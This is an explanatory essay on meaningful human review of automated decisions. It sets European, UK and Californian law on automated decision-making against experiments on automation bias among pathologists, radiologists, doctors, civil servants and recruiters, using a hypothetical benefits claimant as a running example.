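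In Ms Hale's case, unlike in OQ's, one agency both produces the score and refuses the claim. She could still argue that the score played a determining role, because it put her claim in the ten-minute queue and came with a recommendation to refuse. The agency would reply that the reviewer departed from the recommendation. That reply would be strong if a court looked only at her file, but weaker if it looked at the agency's general practice, as the CJEU did with the banks. If claimants who score above 70 almost always lose, a reviewer's occasional changes to the number make little difference to them.

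### Two employees and a fraud signal

The SCHUFA ruling does not address what the human at the end of the process must do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered that question eight months earlier, in cases that a group of London drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts, and with them a source of income, because Uber suspected them of fraud.

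Uber said that its software only raised the suspicion. It said that a specialised team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", as the law firm De Clercq reports.

The appeal court reversed that finding for three of the four drivers in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, explains that Uber's internal protocols required the team to examine facts beyond the software's output. But Uber did not show how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The judges said the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a translation quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose author had advised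 the drivers' lawyer. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

The court therefore required Uber to supply evidence about the individual case. That matters because an affected person rarely knows what happened inside the company. An interview is easier to prove than careful thought, but it is an imperfect sign of it, since an employee can decide before interviewing a driver or study a file closely without calling anyone. An interview still lets the driver mention something the software missed, such as a road closure that explains a detour. Nobody asked Ms Hale anything, so under this approach the agency would have to show in some other way that its reviewer had considered her claim.

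The same court read the right to an explanation more narrowly, as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that the wording also allows a broader reading, which the Austrian data-protection authority adopted in 2020. He points out that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and that the person affected then has just as much interest in knowing how it works. The SCHUFA ruling partly meets this objection, because a score that a human follows closely enough can now count as an automated decision itself.

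In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations of drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Some of these were temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority said a computer had also permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, says the suspensions were usually brief, and plans to appeal. If the fine stands, human review before the final decision will not excuse an earlier automated step that had already cut off someone's income.

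### What the company must explain

Once a decision counts as automated, the person affected can ask for an explanation. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had indicated that she could not be relied on to pay.

When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court had already found that the agency had breached its duty to explain, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought the agency had told her enough. CK went back to court, where an expert advised that she needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor,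 and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check the calculation.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand, so that they can express a view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

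Ms Hale might learn from an explanation of this kind that the system would have scored her at 45 if it had not recorded a return to work after an earlier injury. She could then reply that she had gone back because she could not pay the rent and had lasted only three weeks. She would have a better argument than the refusal letter gave her, but she still would not know whether the agency had good grounds for treating a return to work as a sign of capacity. Many changes would have altered the score, and an agency could also choose to report one that makes the system look sensible.

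The CJEU also addressed the trade secrets defence, which SCHUFA and Uber had both raised. A company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austrian law did. The regulator or court can therefore check whether the company's explanation is true, which would have been useful to CK, whose disclosed score did not match the refusal.

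### Should anyone be judged by an output that nobody can explain?

Some machine-learning models combine so many variables that even their developers cannot say in ordinary terms why a person received a particular score. A court could order a company to reveal its secret formula and still not learn the reasons for the score. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore conclude that institutions should not use such scores to decide important matters about people.

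Their argument begins with the idea that a person who stands to lose something important should be able to contest the decision, which requires knowing the reasons for it. If an institution relies on an output that nobody can explain, it can't give her those reasons and so denies her a fair chance to respond. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on similar grounds. She argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to the institutions that have power over them.

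The main objection is that an unexplained system may be more accurate. Imagine that an agency can choose between two systems for 1,000 valid claims. It can explain the first, which refuses 80 of them, but not the second, which refuses 50. Choosing the first because it can be explained would deny 30 more people an income that the law entitles them to. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that careful testing of results can justify relying on a system that nobody fully understands.

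The comparison with aspirin has limits. Ms Hale cannot refuse the score, whereas a patient can usually refuse a drug. A patient and her doctor also want the same thing from the drug, but an agency under pressure to cut spending may not share Ms Hale's interest in the outcome. If she is one of the 50 people whom the more accurate system wrongly refuses, its overall error rate does not help her, and she needs some way to show that the refusal was wrong.

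One way to give her that is to explain the score. Another is to have an official who has not seen the score decide her claim again from the documents and give their own reasons. She could contest those reasons even if the original score remained unexplained. The argument from explainability is therefore strongest where an unexplained output settles the matter, and weaker where the person can get an independent decision. Such decisions are expensive to provide.

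The test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also requires less than this philosophical argument does. A company can change one item of data, run the model again and report the new result without understanding why the model behaves as it does. If courts accept that as a sufficient explanation, a company could comply with the GDPR while using a system that nobody can really explain. But the CJEU said that complexity does not excuse a company from describing the principles it applied, so a court could still require more.

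### Thresholds in other laws

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions for allowing solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make the contract exception much easier to use in lending, where a bank employee could nearly always review the application instead. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so disputes about token human involvement would continue. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

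The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these restrictions would cover Ms Hale's claim. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

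The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, gives a more practical account in its guidance on AI. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh it up and consider all the available input data and other factors, rather than apply it routinely. Ms Hale's reviewer changed the score, so he did not apply the recommendation routinely. But he skipped the physiotherapist's report and had only ten minutes, so he would probably fall short of the guidance.

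In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. How well such a rule protects workers depends on how much a manager must do before the AI is no longer deciding alone. If a signature is enough, an employer can comply by having a manager sign the AI's decision.

The state's privacy regulations, approved a year earlier, are more specific about human involvement in significant decisions by businesses. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Ms Hale's reviewer would struggle to meet the first requirement if these rules applied to him, because he mistook a prediction about returning to work for a measure of her capacity.

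None of these laws limits how far an output may shift a reviewer's judgement, and a score could still anchor a reviewer who met all their requirements. Researchers have run experiments with doctors to test whether this happens to skilled people working on cases they know well.

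## Pathologists and radiologists who see the AI's reading first

Before a laboratory runs certain genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative, which can lead to the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

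*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this task to measure how much an AI's figure changes a specialist's judgment. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

### Estimating the same tissue twice

Each participant estimated the percentage in 20 images without help. Two weeks later they estimated the same images with the AI's figure on the screen and the cells it had detected marked. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They attribute the errors to differences between image collections. For example, they had trained the system on breast cancer, but some of the test images showed bowel cancer.

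They measured anchoring and automation bias separately. Anchoring was any systematic shift from a participant's first estimate towards the AI's figure. For automation bias, they used a cut-off of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one method of DNA sequencing needs. They counted a case as automation bias only if the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off, the AI's figure was on the wrong side, and the participant then moved to the AI's side.

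Suppose the true figure is 20%, a pathologist first estimates 18%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. If she then changes hers to 24%, she has moved towards the AI but is still on the correct side, so this is only anchoring. If she changes it to 30%, it is also automation bias.

In a statistical model of the second estimates, the participants' own first figures had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figures 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so these specialists gave the AI more influence than human advisers tend to get. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The participants could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they could not disregard the bad.

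These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without it. A pathologist who looks at the same tissue again may come closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI, even if she ignores its figure. That could explain part of the 0.74, but it is a less convincing explanation of the 0.30, because in those cases the AI's figure was less accurate than the pathologist's own.

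In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants changed their estimate to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases give an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. The rate must be higher among cases where the participant had been right and the AI was wrong.

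Even so, the average error fell when participants had the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But more of the switches across the line were harmful than helpful.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

The countdown increased the weight on the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 estimates either way, but the errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Because there were so few cases, the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. A countdown on each image is also unlike the pressure of a long queue of samples.

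More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The researchers grouped participants into four experience bands, from under five years to over 15, and measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each band, or 0.18 from the least experienced to the most. Participants who had been confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

By contrast, participants who were more confident in their assisted estimates tended to rely on the AI more. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 with the AI's help. The experiment cannot show whether confidence led people to agree with the AI or agreement made them confident. Either way, a reviewer's statement that he was sure of a decision is little evidence that he reached it independently.

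### Wrong suggestions on breast and brain scans

An earlier experiment with radiologists found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

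| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the grades wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the results don't show how well they would have done alone. Some of the gap between their accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions reflects help from the correct ones as well as harm from the wrong ones.

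*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, praises the experiment but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which may also have encouraged trust. According to research cited in *Bias in the Loop*, people rely on a system more, and make more errors, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Ten correct answers are weak evidence of high accuracy, since a system that is right only 80% of the time would get ten in a row right about once in nine attempts.

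Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few readers, this difference could reflect the abilities of particular people. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite an aviation study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged.

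In a 2026 experiment, ten people read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. Among cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader detected 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie.

The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy scans it flagged when they had its help, up from 21% without it. They seem to have checked its marks and rejected some of them, but nothing on the screen prompted them to check an area it had left unmarked. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation only loosely. On scans with cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with its help, compared with 0.47 without it. This drop is small compared with the fall in detection, so some readers may have looked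 at the cancer and dismissed it.

### Reading before the AI or after it

If seeing the AI's answer first pulls readers towards it, one remedy is to have them record their own answer beforehand. Earlier experiments with members of the public had given mixed results. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, while the other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their diagnosis.

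For each finding, the AI gave a likelihood and added a red flag if the likelihood was 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% among those who decided before seeing it. The difference came mostly from less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were similar, at 67% and 65%.

The researchers also compared findings just below the 60% line with those just above it. The AI's likelihood was almost the same for both, so a large jump in reporting at the line would suggest that the flag itself influenced radiologists. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. For those who decided first, the shares were 25% and 40%. Both groups could see the likelihoods, so showing people how uncertain a system is does not stop them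 from reacting to a cut-off its developers chose.

Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's reading did better than the others when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. On the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree most about the correct answer, those who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 90% and 91%.

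The main drawback of deciding first was that the radiologists then made little use of the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, which was about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. The researchers suggest that the advice was easier to dismiss because going back over a finished diagnosis takes effort. Deciding first may therefore have protected the radiologists from bad advice partly by making them resistant to all advice. They rated the AI as useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

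When radiologists identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had decided before seeing its output would have consulted a colleague in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for those who saw the output from the start. The second group seems to have been more likely to treat disagreement with the AI as a warning. Deciding first did not take longer overall, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

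The experiment left out the animals' medical histories, and no treatment depended on the answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) have since tested the same question in a larger trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others answered with conventional resources and then consulted the AI. In both groups, the system compared the doctor's answers with its own, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

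Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The trial was not large enough to detect a difference as small as three points between the groups' final scores. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Deciding first may therefore have made doctors somewhat less accurate on the answers that would matter most to a patient.

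Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these doctors often changed their answers. Among those who consulted the AI second, scores for the diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. The tasks were quite different, but the comparison suggests that people are more likely to reconsider a decision when the system explains where it disagrees than when it only puts a red triangle beside a finding.

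The AI's answers also depended on who went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. An AI that has received the doctor's opinion may therefore repeat it, and the doctor could mistake this for independent confirmation. An office that wants two independent opinions has to have the doctor and the AI each complete theirs before either receives the other's.

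### When following the AI is rational

Calling these shifts a bias assumes that the readers should have trusted themselves more. If the AI is the better judge, they may have been right to follow it. In the veterinary experiment, the AI alone was right about 94% of findings, more than either group of radiologists. In the trial with doctors, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly above both groups who used it.

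Imagine that a reader and an AI examine the same 100 scans and answer yes or no to whether each shows a disease. The AI is right in 90 cases and the reader, working alone, is right in 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reader will be right in about eight of the ten cases that the AI gets wrong. But he will also be wrong in 18 of the 90 that it gets right. They therefore disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them. The final number of correct answers is

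90 + AI errors the reader corrects − correct AI answers the reader overrides

| What the reader does when they disagree | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers overridden | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Always follows his own view | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| Overrides the AI eight times and is right in six | 6 | 2 | 94 |

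Overriding the AI improves the results only if the reader is right in more than half of the cases where he does it. Knowing that the AI is wrong in ten cases out of 100 does not help him unless he can tell which ten. He also has less to contribute if he and the AI find the same scans difficult. If he would read only two of those ten cases correctly, overriding the AI in exactly those two would raise the number of correct readings from 90 to 92, and he could not do better than that.

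General scepticism is a poor substitute for knowing where the AI fails. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate. But a sceptic who overrides a 90% accurate system without that knowledge will do more harm than good. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the radiology society that published his experiment, that systems could show the probability of each output. That would help if wrong outputs had lower probabilities than correct ones, and if people paid more attention to the probabilities than the veterinary radiologists did.

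The example also shows that the number of correct answers people abandon means little as a measure of automation bias without the number of mistakes they correct. A reader who always follows the AI abandons eight correct answers out of 100 but corrects 18 of his own mistakes, so his policy is a good one. Yet his 8% rate of abandoning correct answers is close to the 7% in the pathology experiment and within the range of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from other medical fields.

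In the pathology experiment, moving estimates across the 25% line to agree with the AI hurt participants' accuracy more than it helped. But the AI was closer to the truth than they were in 297 of 531 comparisons (56%). It is sensible to give an adviser's opinion roughly the same weight as your own when the adviser is about as good as you are and makes different mistakes. Giving the AI's figure an average weight of 0.44 was therefore not a fault in itself, even if it led to some bad results.

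Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 abandoned answers as strong automation bias, which persists even after people have considered the contrary evidence. They address the objection that these experts may have lacked confidence in their own estimates and deferred rationally. They reply that trust in a system is justified only if it matches what the system can do, however unsure its users feel. This is a good answer to the claim that self-doubt excuses any amount of deference.

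These 38 cases were not necessarily strong automation bias, however. The participants had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them, and they may never have formed an opposing view when they looked at the tissue again with the AI's figure on the screen. Jovchevski and colleagues would also judge whether trust is justified by checking if the resulting decisions are correct. That test works over many decisions but not for a single one, because a reader who rightly follows a 90% accurate system will still be wrong in ten cases out of 100.

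### When deference is a fault

Jovchevski and colleagues give a better example of unjustified deference. A loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income will probably repay a loan, but an AI rates her as high risk. The officer follows the AI because it has usually been right, even though he knows its data include too few people with incomes like hers. He has little confidence in his judgment, but he has a specific reason to think the system is unreliable in this case.

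A doctor who has evidence that the AI may be wrong about a case is at fault if they ignore that evidence because the AI is generally accurate. A system that is right in 90% of all cases may be right much less often on some kinds of cases. A pathologist who knows that an AI was trained on breast tissue has a reason to discount its figure for a bowel sample. A radiologist may know from a patient's history that a suspicious shadow is an old surgical scar, which the AI could not determine from the image.

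A radiologist has a weaker reason to override the AI when she merely has a different impression of the same image. She was right in only 80 cases out of 100 when relying on such impressions, and the AI has examined the same image. If she has looked carefully and has no other evidence, she can reasonably follow a system that has performed better in tests. She is not at fault merely because the AI turns out to be wrong. In that case, the hospital that chose the system and vouched for its accuracy should answer to the patient for the error.

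A radiologist who accepts the AI's answer without examining the scan cannot excuse herself by saying that she saw no evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with proper effort, recognise that it contradicts the AI's answer. A pathologist who has only ten seconds for each image may therefore have a defence that she would lack with ten minutes.

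Ms Hale's reviewer would have trouble using the argument for rational deference, which holds only if the AI is better at the question the reader has to answer and someone has tested this. Her doctor's letter addressed the question the reviewer has to answer, but the agency's system answers a different one. The agency also cannot easily test who is more accurate, because nothing later reveals a claimant's true capacity the way a biopsy can confirm a cancer.

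A radiologist usually has no reason to prefer one answer before she sees the scan. But an official deciding on a benefit claim or job application may already hold a stereotype about people like the applicant, and may find advice more convincing when it fits that stereotype.

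## Dutch civil servants and recruiters given biased advice

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, lists catching discrimination among the purposes of human oversight. But a reviewer might pass on a biased recommendation instead of correcting it. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. If Ms Hale's reviewer suspects that people with bad backs exaggerate, he may accept a score of 80 for her that he would have questioned for a claimant who had lost a leg.

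### Choosing which teacher to let go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents, so ordinary citizens could face this choice. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

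The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the researchers made them conflict with the evaluations. The teacher who scored 4 always had a positive or mixed evaluation, and one of her colleagues had the negative one. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the 4 therefore went against the written evidence. The researchers took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who had a good reputation but lost her job because of an algorithm's score.

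In February 2020, 605 members of the public took part in the first experiment. Of those who thought the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% let the lowest-scoring teacher go, compared with 11.9% of those who thought it came from consultants. In a second experiment a month later, with 904 people, the shares were 10.8% for the algorithm and 9.5% for the consultants. In both experiments, about four in five participants let the teacher with the worst evaluation go.

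Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias. Their test is narrower than the usual definition because it asks whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. This comparison is useful because people may defer to any number that looks expert. But few participants deferred to the advice from either source. In the first experiment, 11.2% of the algorithm group let go of the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of those who seemed to follow the score may therefore have been choosing carelessly or for their own reasons.

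The evaluation and the score appeared side by side in a small table, whereas Ms Hale's reviewer has to click to reach her doctor's letter. People seem able to resist a score when the evidence against it is just as easy to see. The experiment had no correct answer, so it can't show whether participants were right to resist. A score that really was 95% accurate might deserve more weight than a colleague's short paragraph.

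### The same score with a Moroccan surname

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For about half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. For the rest, she had a typical Dutch surname. The researchers limited this analysis to the 792 participants of Dutch descent.

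When she had a Moroccan surname, 47 of 383 participants (12.3%) let her go, compared with 35 of 409 (8.6%) when she had a Dutch surname. In the paper's abstract, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that people follow advice more when it fits a stereotype, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice.

Their tables support this less strongly, especially for algorithms. If the surname made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. The result meets that standard only on a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered that prediction in advance, so the test is legitimate but lenient. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, 11.6% let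 the teacher go when the surname was Moroccan and 10.6% when it was Dutch. The sample was too small to show that the effect of the surname really differs between algorithms and consultants.

The experiment also lacked a group that saw no score. Some participants may have been more willing to dismiss a teacher called El Amrani regardless of the advice, which would be ordinary discrimination. To show selective adherence, researchers would have to find that the advice itself had more influence when it matched the stereotype.

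### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

While Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were preparing to repeat the experiment with civil servants, a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had picked out high-risk applications with a learning algorithm that used nationality as one of its criteria. Employees then checked those applications by hand, but still wrongly accused families of fraud. Many of the families had dual nationality, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations had been discriminatory.

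The Dutch government resigned in mid-January 2021, and 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local authorities, the police and other bodies answered the survey that February. Only 4.8% followed the score when they thought it came from an algorithm, compared with 8.6% when they thought it came from consultants, a statistically significant difference.

Among the 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, 5.0% let the lowest-scoring teacher go when she had the Moroccan surname, and 8.3% when she had the Dutch one. The abstract reports only that the researchers found no selective adherence in this group, but their tables show a significant difference in the opposite direction.

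| Who decided, and the stated source of the score | Let go of the lowest-scoring teacher: Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation is that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller (6.9% and 8.8%) and could easily be due to chance.

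But the researchers surveyed no civil servants before the scandal, so they cannot separate its effect from that of professional training. They also acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, because the invitation came from a survey panel with links to the government. A civil servant who knows the public is watching for discrimination may choose differently in a survey than after processing dozens of files in a day. Even if the change was real, nobody knows how long it lasted.

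### Shortlisting equally qualified applicants

An American experiment found that people's choices reproduced almost all of an AI's bias. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations. For each job, participants saw the CVs of five men and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The CVs indicated race through names and memberships of student and cultural associations. For these four men, the researchers chose work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

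In the remaining rounds, participants had to choose either two White men and one non-White man or the reverse. Wilson and colleagues measured how often participants chose two White men. Each participant completed one round without an AI and three with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or strongly biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had found when they ran CVs through three real language models. A strongly biased system recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.

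These are the results for the eight high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner. The last two columns can be calculated from the second, because three of the four qualified men always got an interview.

| AI's recommendations | White majority chosen | Interview chance, White candidate | Interview chance, non-White candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| Moderately favour White men | 75% | 88% | 63% |
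| Strongly favour White men | 90% | 95% | 55% |
| Moderately favour non-White men | 25% | 63% | 88% |
| Strongly favour non-White men | 9% | 55% | 95% |

Participants showed no racial preference without the AI, so the bias in their later choices came from its recommendations. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. White men were the majority in 41% of choices without the AI, 85% when it strongly favoured them and 14% when it strongly favoured the other candidates.

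The 90% figure comes from members of the public, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring, although the trade press headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) presents it as a general rate for recruiters. It also comes from the most extreme bias the researchers tried, and the realistic level produced 75%. Participants chose the unqualified man in about 15% of all rounds, so they were not always careful.

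The candidates' equal merit matters more for interpreting the result, because someone choosing between equally good candidates needs a way to break the tie, and the AI's recommendation is an easy one. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so the experiment does not show that people would follow its advice to pick a worse White candidate over a better Black one. In the Dutch experiments, where a written evaluation contradicted the score, most people ignored the score. Together, the results suggest that reviewers filter out an AI's bias when they have separate evidence about the person, and pass it on when the candidates seem equally good, as most applicants near the cut-off for a shortlist probably do.

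The American results also give little support to selective adherence. For high-status jobs, strong recommendations in favour of White men shifted choices by 41 percentage points, and equally strong recommendations in favour of the other candidates shifted them by 40. If participants had trusted the AI more when its advice fitted a stereotype linking White people with high status, the first shift should have been clearly larger.

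### Professionals who knew the system could discriminate

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on people who make such decisions for a living. The researchers, working for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. An earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in detail.

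The applicants were real people who had each added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals worked without an AI, a third had a "generic" system and a third had a "fair" one.

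The generic system used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. To make the fair system, the researchers removed both, which lowered measured accuracy from about 91% to 85%. They told participants which system they had, and warned those using the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals made little use of either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also followed the fair system no more than the generic one. The Joint Research Centre's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) says overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that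 they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the second might think the overseers followed the AI much more often than they did.

This weak influence still changed which applicants the professionals favoured. Without an AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair system, that preference disappeared. With the generic system, they favoured men despite the warning, and discriminated against Italians. The experiment had no group that used the generic system without a warning, so it cannot show whether the warning reduced the effect.

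The fair system did not remove the professionals' prejudices. They had stated beforehand which types of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices equally whether they used the generic system, the fair system or no system. The AI's bias and the reviewer's bias therefore seem to add up. A reviewer who prefers men and uses a system that favours men will discriminate more than either would alone, while a reviewer with the opposite preference may partly cancel the system's bias.

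In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic system more often when its bias matched their own preferences. This pattern could appear without selective adherence, if preferences and advice each influenced decisions separately. A manager who already prefers men will often agree with a system that favours men, even if he gives its advice no extra weight. Selective adherence would require the professionals' preferences to matter more when an AI's advice supported them, and the researchers found that they did not.

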